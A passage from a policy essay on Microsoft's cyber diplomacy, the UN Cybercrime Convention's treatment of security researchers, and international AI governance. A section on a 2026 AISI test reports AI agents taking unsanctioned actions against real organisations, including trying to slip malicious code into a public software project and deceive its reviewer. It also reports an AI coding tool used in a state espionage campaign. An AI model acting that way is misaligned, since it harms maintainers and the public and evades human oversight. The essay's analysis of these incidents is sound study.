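Article 7 requires states to make it a crime to access "the whole or any part" of a computer system intentionally and "without right". The researcher meant to open the file and had no permission, so this was probably a crime under the basic definition. The researcher's motive and quick reporting make no difference. States may also set heavier penalties for offences that affect critical systems, which could include a hospital's. Article 11's exception for "authorized testing" concerns the possession and sale of hacking tools, and nobody had authorised this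 test anyway.

A state can narrow the offence. Azerbaijan has declared that it will punish illegal access only where someone infringes security measures to obtain data, or has some other dishonest or criminal intent. The researcher would probably be safe there, unless a court decided that changing a web address infringes a security measure. Someone who guessed a password and copied a file as proof could still be punished. Other countries could also legalise ethical hacking, as Microsoft says Belgium has, because Article 21 of the convention leaves legal defences to national law.

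Microsoft proposed wording in 2023 that would have made every country require "criminal intent". This should protect a researcher who enters a hospital's system only to get a flaw fixed. But a court could read the phrase as the intention to commit the offence, and if the offence is entering a system without permission, the researcher did intend to commit it.

In 2024 Microsoft also asked for a smaller change, from "may" to "shall" in the paragraph that lets states narrow the offence. This might have achieved very little, because the paragraph seems to let states choose which condition to require. One option is that the computer is connected to another computer, which is true of almost any hospital system. Microsoft also wanted an explicit exemption for good-faith research, which would have been much better.

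The hospital also has reason to object, because it can't tell a well-meaning researcher from a thief during an intrusion, and a careless test could shut down a system that patients need. If anyone could escape conviction by claiming to be a researcher, thieves would do so. A good exemption would therefore have conditions, such as reporting the flaw quickly and taking no more data than necessary.

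If the act was legal in the country where the researcher lived, that country would not have to extradite them. It could also refuse to hand over evidence, though it would normally have to preserve the data if asked. Researchers already face much of this risk because the Budapest Convention defines illegal access in almost the same words as the UN treaty. The UN treaty would extend the risk to more countries, including some with less independent courts.

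### The case for the convention

Ghada Waly, then head of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), called the convention's adoption a "major victory" for multilateralism and a step forward against child sexual abuse, online scams and money laundering (Global Issues, 2024, *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty*). Supporters say police in different countries need common definitions and a reliable way to exchange evidence. CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* describes the convention as the first global framework for electronic evidence in serious cases. Global Issues' *One wrong letter* (2025) says it also provides for victim compensation and the removal of illegal content.

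These are real benefits, especially for countries outside the Budapest system, but the standards may be less widely shared than UNODC hopes. Qatar, one of the first three members, has already opted out of the area that Waly mentioned first. It has declared that it is not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because it considers them contrary to Sharia, its own laws and its social values. It may well punish the same acts under other laws.

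The convention is also meant to end safe havens for cybercriminals. If a state refuses to extradite someone solely because that person is its citizen, it must pass the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks. Microsoft also wanted stronger extradition rules, and Ciglic has often complained about governments that tolerate criminals on their soil. This binding duty is an improvement on the voluntary norm of due diligence. But the prosecutors only have to treat the case like any comparable one, so a government that protects a gang can let them look at the evidence and drop the case.

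Supporters also point to the convention's safeguards, which are more numerous than critics sometimes suggest. Under Article 6, nobody may interpret the convention as permitting the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression. Iran repeatedly called for votes to delete that language and lost, with Russia and India among the states on its side, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* on Kris Yotam's wiki. A state can also refuse to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that a request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions.

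These clauses should protect people whose data is in a country that wants to protect them. They are much less useful when two repressive governments cooperate, because neither has a reason to refuse. Other members might object, but all three states that have ratified the convention opted out of the clause on taking disputes to the International Court of Justice.

### Where human rights groups agreed with Microsoft

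Microsoft and human rights groups wanted many of the same changes, including a narrower scope, stronger safeguards and protection for security researchers. In a statement on CircleID (2024), civil society groups warned that the draft would discourage research that makes systems safer. They were also concerned about activists, whistleblowers and journalists, who may need to obtain or publish information that a government or company wants to hide. An exemption that covered only security testing would do little to protect whistleblowers.

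Microsoft saw the Budapest Convention as a working treaty that more states should join. Human Rights Watch (2021), by contrast, noted that human rights experts had long criticised it for weak safeguards, and ideally wanted the UN talks to improve on them.

Some of Microsoft's demands mainly concerned its own business. It wanted protection from liability for companies that comply with the treaty in good faith, and clearer rules for cases where complying with one country's data request would break another's law. It also wanted the police to go first to the organisation that controls the data, and only then to its cloud provider. That could be quicker and fairer to the customer, and would also leave Microsoft with fewer requests to handle.

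They shared a concern about additional protocols, which events have partly borne out. The Atlantic Council's *The UN finally advances a convention on cybercrime* explains that Russia, China and others had secured talks on a protocol that could add more crimes. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating one. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that Russia's draft includes extremism, public disorder and offences involving "historical content". China wants to criminalise deliberately spreading false information using AI. It also proposes possible liability for technical support firms that should have known criminals were using their services, which could affect companies like Microsoft.

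The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants states to show first that the convention is insufficient and no other international agreement fills the gap. Any protocol would bind only the states that joined it, but it could still give Russia a treaty against the kinds of speech it failed to get the convention to cover.

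## Whether AI needs new international rules

Ciglic thinks states need very few new rules on AI, at least for security in cyberspace. Many others have called for such rules, including China, which has proposed criminalising AI-assisted disinformation. Ciglic has said little about AI in public, and her clearest remarks come from the UN session of July 2025, where she also complained that states kept blocking Microsoft.

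### The case for using existing rules

The moderator, Sadhvi Saran of the International Telecommunication Union, asked her how the UN could bring diplomats and technical experts closer together. Ciglic replied that states should talk with companies and civil society about new technologies such as AI, and about how to carry out the norms "in real life". She said these talks need not produce new law, because "the vast majority of the time you can take the existing laws". She allowed a few small exceptions but didn't name any. In the Digital Watch transcript, which is garbled here, she says that in the exceptional cases "you might not need a new norm", but she probably meant that you might.

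She didn't set out her reasoning in full, but it seems to go roughly like this:

| Step in the argument | Whose it is |
|---|---|
| Rules for states cover what a state does and the harm it causes, whatever tool it uses | Reconstructed |
| AI mostly helps attackers do familiar things faster | Ciglic's, though she did not connect it with norms |
| States already have rules for those things but have not worked out how to apply them | Partly Ciglic's, from her remarks on carrying out the norms |
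| With rare exceptions, states should discuss how to apply the rules, with outsiders present, instead of writing new ones | Ciglic's |

The idea that rules apply regardless of the tool has good legal support. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the law of armed conflict covers weapons of every kind, including future ones. The norm against damaging critical infrastructure would also mean little if a state could avoid it by using an AI agent. Saran said that a UN working group had found more than 60 international instruments that apply directly to AI. That is a good reason to read the existing rules before writing more, though they may not be strong enough.

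There is also a practical reason, which Ciglic did not give, to avoid new negotiations. Russia used the cybercrime talks to ask for speech offences, and talks on AI would give every government a similar opportunity.

But governments that want few limits can make the same argument. Ganeeva (2026), in *The Role of Private Actors in Military AI Governance*, reports that Israel considers existing law adequate for military AI. Israel adds that concepts such as human control and predictability may help to interpret the law but are not obligations. Ciglic's position is more demanding because she thinks states should face consequences for breaking existing norms, but the two positions could sound much alike in a UN debate.

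Makumane of UNIDIR told the same session that member states find some agreements from ten or more years ago less responsive to today's threats. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* calls for new standards, safeguards and accountability mechanisms for AI-enhanced cyber capabilities, but says governments will find it extremely difficult to agree on them. Ciglic complained in 2017 that nobody had settled what the existing norms meant. More norms would not have fixed that problem, which remained after eight more years of discussion.

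Some of the talks she asked for have begun. According to the United Nations, France and the Paris Peace Forum held a roundtable on AI in cyberspace alongside the Global Mechanism's first plenary in July 2026. The roundtable's stated aim was to share the benefits of AI in cybersecurity more fairly. That is useful, but it does not settle how any norm applies.

### What attackers do with AI

Ciglic told the July 2025 session that AI was so far "a positive story". Defenders were using it to look for vulnerabilities, suggest how to address them, and handle the volume of data, about 80 trillion signals a day at Microsoft. Attackers had started to use it too, but "not consistently, not at scale. Yet". With a few exceptions, they used it as a productivity tool, for drafting better phishing emails or collecting addresses, and the innovative attacks people had feared had not happened.

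This assessment was careful but soon out of date. Microsoft's *Shaping Global Policy for a Secure Future*, published later in 2025, lists vulnerability research and evading detection among the uses of AI the company had observed. These are more serious than improving the wording of emails, although the paper gives no figures on how common they were. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) then reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used the company's coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic had detected the campaign in September, two months after Ciglic spoke.

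In April 2026, Help Net Security ran its interview with Ciglic under its own headline about AI speeding up nation-state cyber programmes. Productivity tools can be expected to speed up work, but when attackers can leave most of an operation to software, a small team can also attempt what used to need a large one.

It is harder to judge whether defenders still gain more overall, because nobody can count the attacks that a well-defended network avoided. Microsoft also sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to be optimistic. Microsoft admits in its own paper that a shortage of skills keeps many defenders from using AI. At the small water utilities that Ciglic wrote about in 2023, for example, an AI tool may find a flaw, but somebody still needs the time and money to fix it.

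### An agent that attacked without being told to

The existing rules assume that a person or government decided to attack, but in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a case where nobody had. It was testing seven AI models on a cyber security challenge, with access to the open internet and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

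In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the person reviewing it. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found that no harm resulted. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it from doing so. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led it to believe that it could not solve the task by legitimate means. When AISI published the report, it could not yet tell to what extent the agent thought it was in a fictional exercise. AISI's follow-up that October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why the model had pursued the attack.

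The following analysis of how the UN norms apply is the author's own, not Ciglic's or AISI's.

Britain is the obvious state to hold responsible for the agent. AISI is part of a government department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Under the law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for its own organs even when an official exceeds instructions, and it would be strange if Britain could escape responsibility because software had exceeded them instead. Another state would still have to show that Britain had broken an obligation, which is difficult when the attempt failed.

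Due diligence adds little here, because that norm covers only what a state knowingly allows. The behaviour began on 25 July, and Britain acted once it knew: AISI noticed the behaviour on the 28th and contained the incident within about an hour. Before that, AISI had chosen to allow internet access and, by its own account, had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. The word "knowingly" doesn't clearly cover a government that should have foreseen a problem but didn't.

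The norm would matter more if a company had run the test. Anthropic found four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. Its model, Claude, was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The governments of the countries involved could not have stopped something they had not heard about. On a strict reading, the norm might not apply, because it concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which lawyers normally take to mean acts of states, and no state was acting.

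The supply-chain norm fits better. Under it, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain's integrity and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions. Britain could reasonably have limited the agents' internet access and watched the test live, both of which AISI has since decided to do. The United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, could set conditions for when developers let outside testers remove safety filters. The part about spreading malicious tools is less helpful, because a general-purpose model is hard to call a malicious tool.

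Neither norm places a direct duty on the developers or on GitHub, the platform where the agent approached the software project. After AISI contacted GitHub, which Microsoft owns, the platform helped remove what the agent had left behind. Makumane noted at the WSIS session that the norms include expectations of companies, which governments can build into national policy. Until a government does so, much depends on companies' terms of service and on attentive reviewers.

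Ciglic's position therefore holds up fairly well on who should be responsible for the agent and what Britain had to do after it found out. It is weaker on prevention and on warning the people affected. AISI did warn them, but no norm clearly required it to. States could agree that "reasonable steps" include live monitoring of risky tests and prompt warnings. Diplomats might call this an interpretation of an existing norm, and Ciglic would presumably support it, but it would look much like a new norm to a laboratory that had to change its procedures.

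### RAISE

Microsoft already helps run the kind of discussion Ciglic recommends. In March 2024 UNIDIR and Microsoft launched the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) in Bellagio, Italy, to discuss AI in security and defence. In her March 2026 interview with Microsoft, Ciglic said RAISE was meant to turn high-level debates into practical guidance and safeguards that governments and industry can implement. "As technology evolves, so should the responses," she added. Microsoft's policy paper says that RAISE also works from existing rules, including humanitarian law, human rights law and the established cyber norms.

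UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members, including Ciglic and her colleague Michael Karimian. The others include Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, two Chinese academics, an engineer at an American research laboratory, and researchers from Indian and Pakistani think tanks. Some members prefer not to be listed. Microsoft can talk with people from Russia and China there without the approval it needs from states to join the UN's cyber talks. But membership implies no position on security issues, so nothing Kozyulin accepts in the roundtable commits the Russian government.

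The group chose six themes: building knowledge, the human element, trust, data practices, managing systems throughout their life cycle, and destabilisation. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) records a RAISE workshop in June 2025 where Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross explained the life-cycle theme. She argued that developers should build legal requirements into a military system from the start, because a legal review at the end would come too late to change much. They should then check that the system works where an army will use it, and teach soldiers how it fails.

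RAISE has held two large conferences in Geneva. UNIDIR says nearly 500 people took part in the first, on 27 and 28 March 2025. Karimian spoke on a panel of technology leaders, according to the programme in UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025). Microsoft says the event influenced submissions to the UN secretary-general's report on military AI, but gives no examples.

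The second conference, on 18 and 19 June 2026, immediately followed informal talks between states on the same subject. UNIDIR (2026) announced that Microsoft co-sponsored it. Ciglic is not in either year's programme. In 2026 Karimian again spoke for Microsoft, on a panel about turning international norms into industry practice. According to UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026), his fellow panellists included staff from the arms companies Helsing and Kongsberg, and Palantir gave a demonstration. Diplomats from China, Russia and France spoke on the second day.

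Military suppliers are useful participants because they know what their systems can do, but it is more awkward for one of them to help convene and fund the discussion. Ganeeva, who worked at Microsoft until 2021, counts RAISE among the ways the company influences policy while supplying Israel's military, but does not attack RAISE itself. Ganeeva cites press reports of a three-year contract from 2021 worth $133 million and 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024.

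Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of use. It also said it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, and that it had granted the ministry an exception to its terms after the attack of 7 October 2023. Ganeeva concludes that the state, not the company, sets the conditions in practice. That September, Brad Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off a unit of the ministry from some cloud and AI services, after the *Guardian* reported on mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft can evidently restrain a military customer, but in this case it did so only after journalists uncovered the problem.

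Microsoft does not seem to have replied directly to the objection about RAISE. Karimian came closest at the June 2025 workshop, arguing that companies are well placed to spot risks early and have a responsibility to prevent abuses of their products. That is a good reason to invite Microsoft to the roundtable, but not to have it as a sponsor. UNIDIR calls the roundtable neutral and independent, but the roundtable relies on voluntary funding. Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a RAISE member, told the workshop that such platforms struggle to find money. More government funding would make Microsoft's share matter less.

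George Aden Maggett, a judge on Egypt's Supreme Court, asked the same workshop who is responsible when companies in rich countries make technology that harms people in poorer ones. The panellists answered that everyone shares the responsibility, which may be true but would not help an injured person decide whom to sue.

### The UN, the OECD, the G7 and the Paris Call

Microsoft once wanted a binding Digital Geneva Convention for cyberspace, but its approach to AI is more flexible. Ganeeva notes that in its 2024 book on global governance, the company prefers soft law among "smaller groups of like-minded states" to formal treaties. Microsoft may have learned from how little its convention proposal achieved. It may also find binding rules less attractive for AI because they could apply to its own products, whereas the convention would mainly have bound governments.

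All UN member states agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to work together on AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly followed up by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue lets governments and others exchange views, but neither can make binding rules. Both also exclude military AI, which is RAISE's subject, and leave it to other forums.

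Microsoft's role in these two bodies is hard to trace. Erika Moret, who handles its UN relations, spoke about companies' human rights duties on a panel that also discussed the Compact, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* (2025). Euronews' *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief* (2026) reports that the company's head of responsible AI argued in July 2026 that countries can control their own AI without "doing it alone".

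The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. They are voluntary and cover topics such as transparency, safety and accountability. The G7's Hiroshima Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, and the OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow it. Microsoft was among the first 20 organisations to submit one, in 2025. Microsoft's policy paper mentions the OECD only as a forum for seeking more consistent cybersecurity regulation. There is no known statement by Ciglic on the OECD principles or the Hiroshima Process, and colleagues who work on responsible AI probably deal with both.

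Another colleague, John Khiangte, said in New Delhi in May 2026 that differing national rules on AI could make it harder for countries to work together on cyber threats. New Kerala's *Fragmentation of global AI regulations could weaken cyber collaboration* (2026) reports that he wanted common standards for AI infrastructure and deployment. This is compatible with Ciglic's view, because technical standards cover how companies build and run systems, while the norms she was discussing concern how states behave.

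Microsoft has since accepted some new commitments. On 9 November 2026 it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is separate from the 2018 Paris Call. Nine other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six countries, including France and Canada, also signed. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Such alerts would help in a case like AISI's, where the norms are weakest. But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

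Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Ciglic has not asked for anything like this on AI, although Smith's 2017 plan for cyberspace included an independent body to investigate attacks. The UN's last working group on cyber security took more than four years to reach modest results, and Guterres wants much more within one year. A framework without the United States and China would also leave out the countries that develop most of the leading models.
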